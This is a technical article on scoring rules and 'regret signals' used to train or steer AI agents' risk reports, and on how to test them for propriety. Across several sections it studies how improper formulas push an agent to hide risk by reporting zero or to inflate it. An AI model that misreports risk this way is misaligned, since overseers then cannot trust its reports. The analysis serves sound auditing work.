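# Whether ad hoc regret signals give an agent incentives to report risk honestly

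## Regret signals, risk reports and what honesty means

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other software. Some developers have the agent state how risky an action is before it acts, so that a person or another program can let the action through, ask for a backup or step in. The stated risk is useful only if it reflects the information the agent has. After the action, developers therefore often compare the stated risk with what happened and give the agent a number based on the comparison, called a regret signal.

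The formula behind a regret signal is often ad hoc, and even one that looks sensible can reward an agent for reporting more or less risk than it believes there is. Weather forecasters faced the same problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems led forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. The theory of scoring rules grew out of that problem, and it applies to agents with little change.

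Take an agent that is about to run a database migration, a change to the structure of a live database. It has read the script and checked the tables, and its information supports a 5% chance that the migration loses data. That probability is its belief, p = 0.05. The agent states a risk report r, a number from 0 to 1, and runs the migration. The outcome Y is 1 if data is lost and 0 if not. A formula then turns r and Y into the regret signal. The report is honest when r = p, inflated when r is above p and deflated when r is below it. (Many systems ask for a confidence c that the action will succeed. Where failure is the harm, r = 1 − c and everything carries over.)

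The developer never sees p. In hindsight, the best report looks like 0 if the data survives and 1 if it is lost. No single outcome can show that 0.05 was the honest answer, so a formula can only favour honesty on average.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a score or a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. If an agent believes that harm has probability p, its expected score for a report is p times the score if harm occurs, plus (1 − p) times the score if it does not. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For example, a formula that always returns zero is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the agent no reason to choose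 one report over another. Some authors use "proper" for the strict property and "weakly proper" for the loose one, so an auditor should check which of the two a paper proves.

A payment rule that seems to reward accuracy can easily encourage lying. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports a 100% chance of sun instead, her expected payment rises to 0.70.

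The Brier score, (r − Y)², avoids this. It is a penalty, so lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every value.) The proof that it is strictly proper takes three lines:

E[(r − Y)²] = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the report can't change it. The second term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise.

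The log score is the other common choice. Its penalty is −ln r if harm occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, and setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero again gives r = p. It differs from the Brier score mainly near the ends of the scale. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The log penalty has no upper limit, and an agent that reports zero risk and then loses data incurs an infinite one. For the migration, with p = 0.05, the two rules compare like this:

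| Report r | Expected Brier penalty | Excess over honest report | Expected log penalty | Excess over honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0025 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.0491 | 0.0016 | 0.240 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 (honest) | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0700 | 0.0225 | 0.292 | 0.094 |

Both rules give the honest report the best average score, but under the Brier score the difference is small. An agent that rounds its 5% risk estimate down to zero loses only 0.0025 on average, and it scores slightly better than the honest agent in the 95% of runs where nothing goes wrong. Neyman recommends the log score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, as it often does with rare harms.

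Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves it strictly proper. Flipping its sign turns a penalty into a reward, which the agent should maximise rather than minimise. So the reward 1 − (c − Y)², where Y now stands for success, is one minus the Brier score and gives the agent the same incentives.

The term (r − p)² is the amount an agent should expect to lose if it believes p and reports r. As Neyman notes of proper rules in general, it is also the amount an agent loses if the true probability is p and it sincerely believes r. Because the score depends only on the report and the outcome, the penalty is the same for a false report and an honest mistake, so a bad average score does not prove that the agent was dishonest.

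### Honest, calibrated, informative

Honesty, calibration and discrimination are three properties of risk reports that get mixed up. A report is honest if it matches the agent's belief about the risk. Reports are calibrated if, for each risk level r, harm occurs in a share r of the cases where the agent reported r. Discrimination is how well the reports rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

Brier already gave an example of calibration without discrimination. He examined ten rain forecasts, and it rained three times. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best to say 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. This scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.19 for the actual forecasts.

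The migration agent can be in the same position. Suppose it runs 1,000 migrations, of which 900 are routine with a 1% risk of data loss and 100 are awkward with a 41% risk. On average, 9 routine and 41 awkward migrations lose data, which is 5% of the total. An agent that reports 5% every time is therefore calibrated. Its reports are honest but uninformative if it cannot tell the two kinds apart. If it can, they are dishonest, because they overstate the risk 900 times and understate it 100 times, and a calibration check alone would not catch this. The Brier penalty does distinguish the two policies, averaging 0.0475 for the constant report and 0.0331 for an agent that reports 1% and 41%.

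Honesty doesn't guarantee calibration either. If misleading information supports a 1% risk of data loss for migrations that actually lose data 10% of the time, an agent that honestly reports 1% is badly calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts reports into bins, often ten of equal width, finds the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the reports. A score of 0 is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case received a higher report than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the constant agent and the agent that reports 1% and 41% both have an ECE of 0, but the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and the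 second about 0.88. An agent that halves every honest report keeps the AUROC of about 0.88, because halving preserves the order, but its ECE rises to 0.025.

ECE and AUROC can each mislead when read alone. An agent that always reports zero risk has an ECE of only 0.05 here, because losses are rare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies an agent that states at every step how confident it is that the whole task will succeed. On recorded runs of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training raised the AUROC of that confidence from 0.517 to 0.681. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787, so part of what AUROC measured was how far along the attempt was. After statistical correction for step number and length, the trained confidence still reached 0.626, so some of the gain was real.

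### What "regret" already means

Researchers use the word "regret" in at least three exact senses, and a handmade regret signal need not match any of them.

In online learning, the study of algorithms that learn from data as it arrives, regret measures how much worse an algorithm did than the best fixed choice. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, sees the right answer and receives a penalty equal to the squared gap. The player's regret after T rounds is their total penalty minus the total for the best single guess, chosen in hindsight and used in every round. Suppose five of 100 migrations end in a loss. The best fixed report is 0.05, with a total penalty of 4.75. An agent that reported 0.20 throughout has a total penalty of 7.00, so its regret is 2.25. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) applies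 this measure to language models. An algorithm counts as "no-regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This standard is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that reported 5% on every migration would have no regret even if it knew which ones were dangerous.

In decision theory, the regret of a single choice is its loss minus the loss from the best available choice, given how things turned out. Say a backup takes one hour and removes any need to rebuild lost data, which would take 40 hours. An agent that skips the backup and loses data has a regret of 39 hours. If nothing goes wrong, its regret is zero, and an agent that made the backup has a regret of one hour. At a 5% risk of data loss, skipping the backup takes two hours on average, so making it is the better decision, even though it has the higher regret in 95% of cases. Orabona traces the idea to the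 statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the word "regret", which seems to have come from John Milnor, because he thought it was emotionally charged and apt to suggest that the loss always becomes known.

The third sense applies to forecasts and is the closest to the question of honest reports. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, define the regret of a stated probability as its expected penalty minus the lowest expected penalty any statement could achieve. Under a proper rule, the honest statement achieves that minimum, so regret is the expected extra penalty for stating anything else. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses the name "point-wise regret" for the same quantity. For the Brier score, regret is (r − p)², shown in the excess column of the table above.

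Forecast regret takes other forms under other proper rules. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sets out that it is always a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that generally changes when its two arguments are swapped. Squared distance is the exception. With p = 0.05, the regret under the Brier score is 0.0016 for a report of either 1% or 9%. Under the log score, it is about 0.041 for 1% and 0.011 for 9%, so understating the risk by four percentage points produces more than three times as much regret as overstating it by four.

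Forecast regret would be the ideal signal, but nobody can compute it from one case because it depends on p. A strictly proper penalty uses only r and Y, and its average equals the forecast regret plus an amount that the report doesn't affect, so lowering one lowers the other. An ad hoc signal also uses only r and Y, but we have to check algebraically whether its average has the same property, because calling it "regret" doesn't guarantee that it does.

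### Three ways a signal acts on an agent

A signal creates an incentive if it moves reports in some direction. Brier's forecasters shaded their forecasts to suit a scoring system they understood. An agent's reports can move even if the agent does not know the formula, plan around it or want a high score. The argument also does not assume a scheming agent, meaning one that deceives its developers in pursuit of its own ends. What the incentive consists of depends on how the developer uses the signal.

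Hathidara uses the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. The agent attempts each task several times, and every step in an attempt gets the attempt's outcome as its label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for a step is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence, and the training method, GRPO, reinforces steps that score above the group average. If q is the probability of eventual success given what the agent has seen so far, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)², which peaks at c = q. On the live ALFWorld agent, training with rewards built around this one cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12.

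The incentive here is that updates move reports towards whatever value maximises the average reward. If a badly chosen formula gives the highest average reward for reporting zero risk, reports move towards zero. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same effect in ordinary statistics, where an analyst who fits a model by maximising a strictly proper score gets estimates that approach the true parameter as data accumulates. The choice of score determines where the estimates end up, even though a parameter has no motives.

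**As a correction to a running estimate.** Some systems store a risk estimate for each kind of action and adjust it after every outcome. The simplest version is a running average, which adds (Y − r)/t to the old estimate r after the t-th migration. This scheme doesn't maximise anything. The estimate settles where the corrections average zero, which happens only at r = p because the average of Y − r is p − r. Orabona proves that in the squared-gap guessing game this strategy keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks to defeat it.

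Y − r works well as a correction but would be a bad reward, because an agent would maximise it by reporting zero every time. An auditor therefore has to know how a system uses the signal before judging the formula. The best estimate also depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, the best fixed guess is the median of the outcomes (the proof is an exercise in Orabona). With five losses in 100 migrations, the median is zero.

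**The signal can be a note in the agent's memory or prompt.** The system writes something like "you reported 5%, data was lost, penalty 0.90" into text that the agent reads before its next task, and the model itself does not change. This is the loosest of the three kinds of incentive. If the prompt also gives the formula and asks for a good score, a capable model can work out the best report, and the theory applies directly. Otherwise the effect depends on how the model interprets the note, and a strictly proper formula does not guarantee any particular interpretation.

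Such notes change behaviour, sometimes for the better. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gave two models a memory of risk feedback over 52 weekly trading decisions. One model's calibration score rose from 0.526 to 0.650 and the other's from 0.507 to 0.700. These scores compare earlier decisions with later ones, so changes in the market may account for part of the rise. Regret in the established sense can also serve as the note. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), agents in repeated routing games saw a history of either their payoffs or their regrets.

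A note records a single outcome, which is mostly luck. Data loss follows an honest report of 5% risk one time in twenty, and the resulting note looks like a reprimand. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how much this kind of luck affects later decisions, though the decisions were choices between tools, not risk reports. In each of 256 invented work settings, an agent had two tools, one clearly more reliable on a long record. A scripted earlier run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then saw both the lesson and the full record before choosing a tool. Across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson.

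Some of those choices are defensible, because where the record did not say that failures were independent, a recent failure could be a sign of a persistent fault. The effect was much larger in those cases. It also varied a lot between models, with six showing it clearly and five showing little or none. Nobody had tampered with the memory, and no training had taken place. When Nakayashiki told the model that wrote the lesson to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which was the same after success and failure and explicitly allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

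## Testing a formula for yes-or-no harms

If a regret signal for a yes-or-no harm depends only on the report r and the outcome Y, two curves describe it completely, however complicated its code. The curve a(r) gives the penalty for each report if the harm occurs, and b(r) gives the penalty if it doesn't. From these curves, an auditor can work out which report has the lowest average penalty for a given probability of harm.

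### The expected-score test

1. Write down a(r), the penalty when Y = 1, and b(r), the penalty when Y = 0. If the formula gives a reward, flip its sign first.
2. Pick a belief p and form the expected penalty, p·a(r) + (1 − p)·b(r).
3. Find the report between 0 and 1 that makes this sum smallest. Check both ends of the scale as well as any point where the slope is zero.
4. Compare that report with p, then repeat for other beliefs.

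The formula is strictly proper if, for every p, the sum is smallest at r = p and nowhere else. With the cubed gap |r − Y|³, the sum is smallest at the honest report when p = 0.5, but at an inflated report for every p between 0 and 0.5, so an auditor who tested only p = 0.5 would pass a bad formula.

Take the absolute gap |r − Y|, which is probably the first formula most people would write. The penalty is 1 − r if harm occurs and r if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

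p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

For the migration agent, with p = 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.90r, which increases with the reported risk r. Reporting the risk honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.095, while reporting zero gives 0.05, so hiding the risk cuts the expected penalty almost in half. Zero is the best report whenever p is below one half. Above one half the best report is 1, and at exactly one half all reports give the same expected penalty.

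Researchers have proposed a close relative of this formula as a reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, reward a model for a small absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that this reward is not proper either. (The smoothing matters, because a smoothed accuracy is no longer a yes-or-no outcome.)

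An auditor can run the test numerically instead of using algebra. Trying 101 reports against 99 beliefs takes about 10,000 calculations, and it works even on formulas with special cases and cut-offs that are hard to differentiate by hand. The search should cover the values that the agent can state. Suppose the scale has steps of 0.1 and the agent believes the risk is 4%. Its best report is 0, the nearer value, under the Brier score, but 0.1 under the log score, because a report of 0 risks an infinite penalty. Tan and colleagues prove, for a broad class of proper rewards, that the best report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability.

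Regret signals usually come with other terms, and the test shows which of them are harmless. A term that doesn't involve r, such as a fixed bonus for a migration that loses no data, adds the same amount to every report's score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves this for a reward that combines a bonus for a correct answer with a score for the stated confidence: for any given answer, the expected reward peaks at the honest confidence if and only if the scoring part is proper. A term that does involve r can move the peak. Suppose a developer who wants fewer alarms adds 0.1r to the Brier penalty. The expected penalty becomes p(1 − p) + (r − p)² + 0.1r, which is smallest at r = p − 0.05, or at zero if that is negative. The migration agent's best report therefore falls from 5% to 0%.

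Some formulas pass the test only in its weak form. Suppose the signal is 0 if the report falls on the correct side of 0.5 and 1 otherwise. This is a version of the zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery list as proper but not strictly proper. If the agent believes the harm has a 5% chance of occurring, every report below 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.05. The honest report therefore does no better than a report of 0 or 0.49, so training on this signal doesn't stop reports from drifting anywhere below 0.5.

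### A condition on the two penalties

For smooth penalties there is a quicker check, which needs no search over reports. The slope of the expected penalty at report r is p·a′(r) + (1 − p)·b′(r). If honesty is always best, this slope must be zero at r = p, whatever p is. Rearranging gives

−a′(r)/(1 − r) = b′(r)/r for every r between 0 and 1.

*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) gives this derivation and calls the common value, w(r), the weight function. Conversely, if the two sides agree everywhere and w is positive, the slope of the expected penalty is w(r)(r − p). This is negative when r is below the belief p and positive when r is above it, so the honest report is the only minimum. Tan and colleagues state the same condition for rewards. If a correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), then f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c must be equal and never positive.

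Both sides equal 2 for the Brier score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the log score. For the absolute gap, the left side is 1/(1 − r) and the right side is 1/r, which are equal only at r = 0.5.

The condition also gives an even faster screen. Since w can't be negative, the penalty after harm must never rise as the reported risk rises, and the penalty after no harm must never fall. A formula that breaks either rule is improper. Passing the screen doesn't show that a formula is proper, since the absolute gap obeys both rules and is still improper.

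The weight function also determines how much a misreport adds to the agent's expected penalty. The added penalty is the integral of the slope w(s)(s − p) from the belief p to the report r, so an error of a given size adds more where w is large. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score has a weight of about 21 at 5% risk and 4 at 50%, so it penalizes small errors much more near zero than near 50%.

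A designer who has fixed one of the two penalties has no freedom left in the other, apart from an added constant. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) puts it that properness alone completely specifies one from the other. Suppose the developer likes the way the absolute gap treats false alarms, with a charge of r when nothing goes wrong. Then b′(r) = 1 and w(r) = 1/r, so the slope of the harm penalty has to be −(1 − r)/r. The penalty with that slope is

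a(r) = −ln r − (1 − r).

If data is lost after a report of 5%, this penalty is 2.05, whereas the absolute gap would give 0.95. After a report of 1% it is 3.62, and it grows without limit as the report approaches zero. So a linear penalty for false alarms is acceptable only alongside a much steeper penalty for missed harm. Tan and colleagues use the same pair of curves, written for confidence instead of risk, and call it "Brier-log hybrid".

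### The convex-function characterisation

The derivative condition applies only to smooth penalties. Leonard Savage published a more general result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version.

For a fixed report r, the expected penalty p·a(r) + (1 − p)·b(r) is a straight line in the belief p, running from b(r) at p = 0 to a(r) at p = 1. The lowest line at each belief gives H(p), the smallest expected penalty that any report can achieve. H is concave because the lower edge of a family of straight lines can only bend downwards. The formula is proper exactly when the line for each report r touches H at p = r, and strictly proper when H also has no straight stretches. Textbooks state the theorem with rewards in place of penalties, which makes the curve convex.

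For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p) is a smooth arch, and the line for each report touches it where p equals that report. For the absolute gap, H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which forms a tent. The lines for reports 0 and 1 form its two sides, and the lines for all reports cross at its peak, p = 0.5. The line for a 5% report lies above the tent everywhere except at the peak, so 5% is a best report only if the agent's belief is exactly one half.

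The theorem also works as a recipe. Choose any concave curve H and set

a(r) = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r),
b(r) = H(r) − rH′(r).

The result is always a proper penalty. With H(r) = r(1 − r), the recipe gives (1 − r)² if the harm happens and r² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score again. Gneiting and Raftery show that every regular proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. A rule is regular if its penalty can be infinite only when the report gave probability zero to what happened. Their result also covers curves with corners, where the derivative doesn't exist and any supporting slope can be used instead. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) confirms that a strictly convex function produces only strictly proper rules, even when some scores are infinite.

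### Best reports for common formulas

The table below applies the test to formulas that a developer might write. Each formula is a penalty, so the agent does best by minimizing its average value.

| Penalty | Best report | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, (r − Y)² | p | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Log score | p | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Absolute gap, \|r − Y\| | 0 below p = ½, 1 above | 0 | 0 |
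| Signed gap, r − Y | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gap, Y − r | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided gap, max(0, Y − r) | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided gap, max(0, r − Y) | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of the gap, \|r − Y\|^0.5 | 0 below p = ½, 1 above | 0 | 0 |
| \|r − Y\|^1.5 | odds of p, squared | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| Cubed gap, \|r − Y\|³ | square root of the odds of p | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Fourth power, \|r − Y\|⁴ | cube root of the odds of p | 0.27 | 0.43 |
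| Squared gap, missed harm × 5 | odds of p, times 5 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Absolute gap, missed harm × 5 | 0 below p = 1/6, 1 above | 0 | 1 |
| Squared gap plus a fee of 0.1r | p − 0.05, but not below 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Several entries use odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 5% risk has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

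**Signed gaps.** If the penalty is r − Y, its expected value is r − p. The agent's belief p is a constant, so the agent minimises the expected penalty by reporting 0 whether it thinks the migration is safe or doomed. If the penalty is Y − r, the expected value is p − r and the best report is 1. Both mistakes are easy to make. A developer who thinks of Y − r as "how much worse things turned out than the agent predicted" will probably use it as a penalty, and the agent can then get a negative penalty by reporting certain disaster before every harmless migration.

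Clipping the signed gap at zero removes the negative penalties, but the agent still has an incentive to misreport. The penalty max(0, Y − r) applies only when data is lost, so its expected value is p(1 − r), which is smallest at r = 1 for any p above zero. Because this formula punishes unreported danger but not false alarms, the agent does best by always reporting the maximum risk. The opposite penalty, max(0, r − Y), has an expected value of (1 − p)r, so the best report is zero for every belief below certainty.

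### Powers of the gap

The squared gap works and the absolute gap doesn't, so it is natural to ask about other powers. For a power k, the expected penalty is p(1 − r)^k + (1 − p)r^k. If k is above 1, setting the slope to zero gives

(r/(1 − r))^(k − 1) = p/(1 − p).

The odds of the best report are the odds of p raised to the power 1/(k − 1). That exponent equals 1 only when k = 2, so honest reporting is the best strategy only when the gap is squared. Higher powers penalize large gaps so heavily that the agent does better by moving its report towards one half. Cubing the gap, for example, turns a 5% belief into a report of about 19%. Powers between 1 and 2 move reports towards the ends of the scale. With k = 1.5, the same belief becomes a report of 0.3%.

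When k is 1 or less, the expected penalty is lowest at one end of the scale. Reporting 0 has an expected penalty of p and reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the agent should choose the report with the smaller penalty. Honest reporting does particularly badly when the penalty is the square root of the gap. At p = 0.05, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.261, more than five times the 0.05 for reporting 0. A developer can also end up with a power below 2 by accident, for example by taking the square root of each Brier penalty to get it "back on the original scale", which turns (r − Y)² into |r − Y|, a power of 1.

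Powers below 1 cause another problem when training moves reports in small steps. The average score, where lower is better, has local minima at reports of 0 and 1 and a peak between them. For the square root and a 30% belief, the peak is at a report of about 0.84. An agent that starts at 0.9 therefore improves its average score by moving towards 1, even though 0 would score better still and the honest report is 0.3.

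In one published comparison of powers, the squared gap did better, though the comparison is far from a clean test of this theory. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained language models to attach a confidence to each sentence they write. This confidence was meant to match the model's "intrinsic confidence", which the researchers estimated by sampling further answers and checking how often they agreed with the sentence. The model also had to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, what share of its confidences would fall within 0.10 of this target. If an answer's confidences were better than average for its group, the program multiplied that part of the learning signal by 2 minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual shares.

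In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replaced the squared gap with the absolute gap, its three-quarter power and its square root, reasoning that these penalise poor self-judgement more heavily. With a gap of 0.5, the squared version multiplies the signal by 1.75 and the square root version by only 1.29. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each version and measured how well its stated confidences matched the target on ten datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. The squared gap scored 0.84, the absolute gap 0.77, the three-quarter power 0.62 and the square root 0.74. Training without a multiplier also scored 0.77, so the absolute gap made no difference and the three-quarter power and square root lowered the score.

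The squared gap performed best, but the expected-score test can't explain much of that result. The target was a graded score, the share of sentences with a faithful confidence, which is a yes-or-no outcome only when the answer has a single sentence. Graded targets have different best reports, which are worked out in the next section. The multiplier also reinforced the answer rather than the prediction of the share, so the incentive on the prediction was indirect at most. The roots produce smaller multipliers whenever the gap is neither 0 nor 1, so the versions differed in the strength of the signal as well as its shape. The theory also doesn't explain why the three-quarter power should do worse than the square root.

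A second appendix comparison is more relevant because its formula rewarded the stated confidences themselves. On the training dataset, the squared gap raised the model's score from 0.60 to 0.65, and the absolute gap lowered it to 0.57. The target was again graded. If a model knew its target exactly, its best report would be the target itself, whatever power of the gap the formula used. The choice of power therefore matters for honesty only to the extent that the model is uncertain about its target. Liu and colleagues did not measure this uncertainty, and the choice of power can also affect how quickly training makes progress.

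### Charging more for missed harm

Losing data is worse than making an unnecessary backup, so developers often want a larger penalty when harm follows a low report. The simplest way is to multiply the harm penalty by a weight W. With the squared gap, the expected penalty becomes Wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = W × p/(1 − p).

The weight multiplies the odds. With W = 5, an agent that believes the risk is 5% (odds of 1 to 19) reports about 21% (odds of 5 to 19), and an agent that believes it is 30% reports about 68%. A weight below 1 lowers the report in the same way.

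This doesn't depend on the squared gap. Take any strictly proper penalty and multiply its harm half by W. The expected penalty, Wp·a(r) + (1 − p)·b(r), is a constant times the unweighted penalty of an agent whose belief has W times the odds, so the best report is that agent's honest one. The weighted log score therefore also turns 5% into 21%. So does an imbalance in the training data. Suppose data losses are rare and the developer copies each one five times into the training set, or keeps only a fifth of the harmless runs. The formula can be a perfectly ordinary Brier score, and the reports will still move towards 21%, because in the data that the agent sees that is how often data is lost. An auditor who checks only the formula would miss this. (The shift in odds is the same for every belief, so a developer who knows W can undo it.)

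With the absolute gap, a weight has a cruder effect. The expected penalty, Wp(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, is a straight line in r, so the best report is still 0 or 1, and W only changes the belief at which it switches, which is p = 1/(1 + W). With W = 5 the switch is at 16.7%, so the migration agent still reports zero and an agent with a 30% belief reports certain harm. Raising W to 20 moves the switch to 4.8%, so the migration agent also reports certain harm, and no weight makes it report 5%.

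A verifier called SEVA has a formula of this type. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, train a language model to judge whether a document supports a claim and to state its confidence in the verdict. One part of the reward adds 0.15 times the confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong. They describe this term as asymmetric calibration. If the verdict has probability q of being right, the expected value of the term is

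0.15qc − 0.10(1 − q)c = (0.25q − 0.10)c.

This is positive when q is above 0.4, so the best confidence is 1. Below 0.4, the best confidence is 0. In terms of risk, this term is the absolute gap with W = 2/3, and the best risk report is zero for any chance of error below 60%. The verdict has only two options, so the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half. A verifier that picks the more likely verdict therefore maximises this term by always stating full confidence, even when it is close to guessing. The other parts of the reward score other parts of the output, such as the reasoning and the quoted evidence, so they do not offset this incentive.

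A weight in the penalty is an odd way to express the severity of harm, because the decision threshold can already account for it. In the earlier example, a backup takes one hour and rebuilding lost data takes 40, so a backup is worth making when the risk is above 2.5%. An honest report of 5% already leads to the right decision. If the developer also sets W = 40 in the penalty, the severity of data loss is counted twice. An agent that believes the risk is 0.1% then does best to report 3.8%, and the system makes a pointless backup.

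A strictly proper rule can still be asymmetric. It can penalize understating a risk more than overstating it by the same amount, while the honest report keeps the best average score. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules don't always reward forecasting skill appropriately, and note that any convex function that treats the two outcomes differently will generate an asymmetric rule. Penalizing understatement more requires a weight function w that is larger at low risks than at high ones. The pair of penalties derived above, r after no harm and −ln r − (1 − r) after harm, has w(r) = 1/r. For the migration agent, the expected extra penalty is 0.040 for a report of 1% and 0.011 for a report of 9%. Under the Brier score, both are 0.0016.

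The asymmetry matters only for an agent that can't report its belief exactly. If its reports scatter around its belief, errors below the belief lose more reward than errors above it, so the agent does better to err slightly upwards. Tan and colleagues order a family of proper rewards by the direction in which each pushes an imperfect agent. They suggest using the family when a model has limited capacity or is hard to train.

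Some of Tan and colleagues' rewards stay within fixed limits. Rewritten for risk, these have a weight proportional to 1/(1 + kr) for a chosen constant k. With k = 4, the weight at zero risk is five times the weight at certain harm. But the weight changes little between 1% and 9%, so for someone who believes the risk is 5%, reporting 1% is penalized only about 1.2 times as heavily as reporting 9%. The unbounded penalty is more asymmetric, with a ratio of almost four, but a single report near zero can produce an enormous penalty.

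### The signed gap as a correction

As a reward or a penalty, the signed gap is about the worst formula in the table, yet the running average described earlier uses it soundly to correct a stored estimate. A simpler version keeps the step size fixed:

r ← r + η(Y − r),

where η (eta) is the step size, between 0 and 1. The average correction is η(p − r), with p now standing for the actual frequency of data loss, so the balance point is still r = p.

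The two uses fit together because Y − r is the downhill slope of half the squared gap, ½(r − Y)², so each correction is a small step towards a lower Brier score. The right reward is a proper penalty with its sign flipped, because a reward measures how good a report was. The right correction is the downhill slope of that penalty, because the system uses it to decide which way to move the report. Testing a correction means finding the estimate at which the average correction is zero and checking that the corrections on either side point towards it, rather than finding the report with the smallest average penalty.

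An estimate with a fixed step keeps fluctuating, unlike the running average, whose steps shrink over time. If outcomes are independent, its long-run variance is ηp(1 − p)/(2 − η). With η = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, as large as the risk, and one data loss lifts the estimate from 0.05 to 0.145. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, but the estimate adjusts more slowly. If it starts at 0.5, its expected value takes 379 migrations to come within one percentage point of the true 5%, compared with 37 for the larger step. In the long run, both step sizes give the correct risk on average, but an individual estimate can be well off.

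Unequal steps bring back the distortion from weighted penalties. Developers may want the system to "learn more from failures", with a step η₁ after harm and a smaller step η₀ after a clean run. The average correction is then pη₁(1 − r) − (1 − p)η₀r, which is zero when

r/(1 − r) = (η₁/η₀) × p/(1 − p).

If the step after harm is five times as large as the step after no harm, the estimate for a 5% risk hovers around 21%, the same value as under the squared gap with W = 5. This is easy to overlook because the update rule has no explicit weight on missed harm.

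Adjusting the estimate by fixed amounts works worse. Suppose a rule adds 0.10 to the risk estimate after every data loss and subtracts 0.01 after every clean run, keeping the result between 0 and 1. The step size no longer depends on how wrong the estimate was, so the rule follows the slope of a weighted absolute gap between the estimate and the outcome. At a 5% risk, the average change is 0.05 × 0.10 − 0.95 × 0.01 = −0.0045, so the estimate falls toward 0, then jumps after each loss and returns to 0 after ten clean runs. At a 30% risk, the average change is +0.023, so the estimate rises toward 1. The average change switches from negative to positive at a risk of 1 in 11, and no risk above or below that produces a stable, accurate estimate.

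A signed gap can act as a correction even when it is called a "reward". *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. During reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer and receives 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it had given to that answer. The paper shows that the average update from this reward points in the same direction as a step that reduces the Brier score. Across three training runs, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

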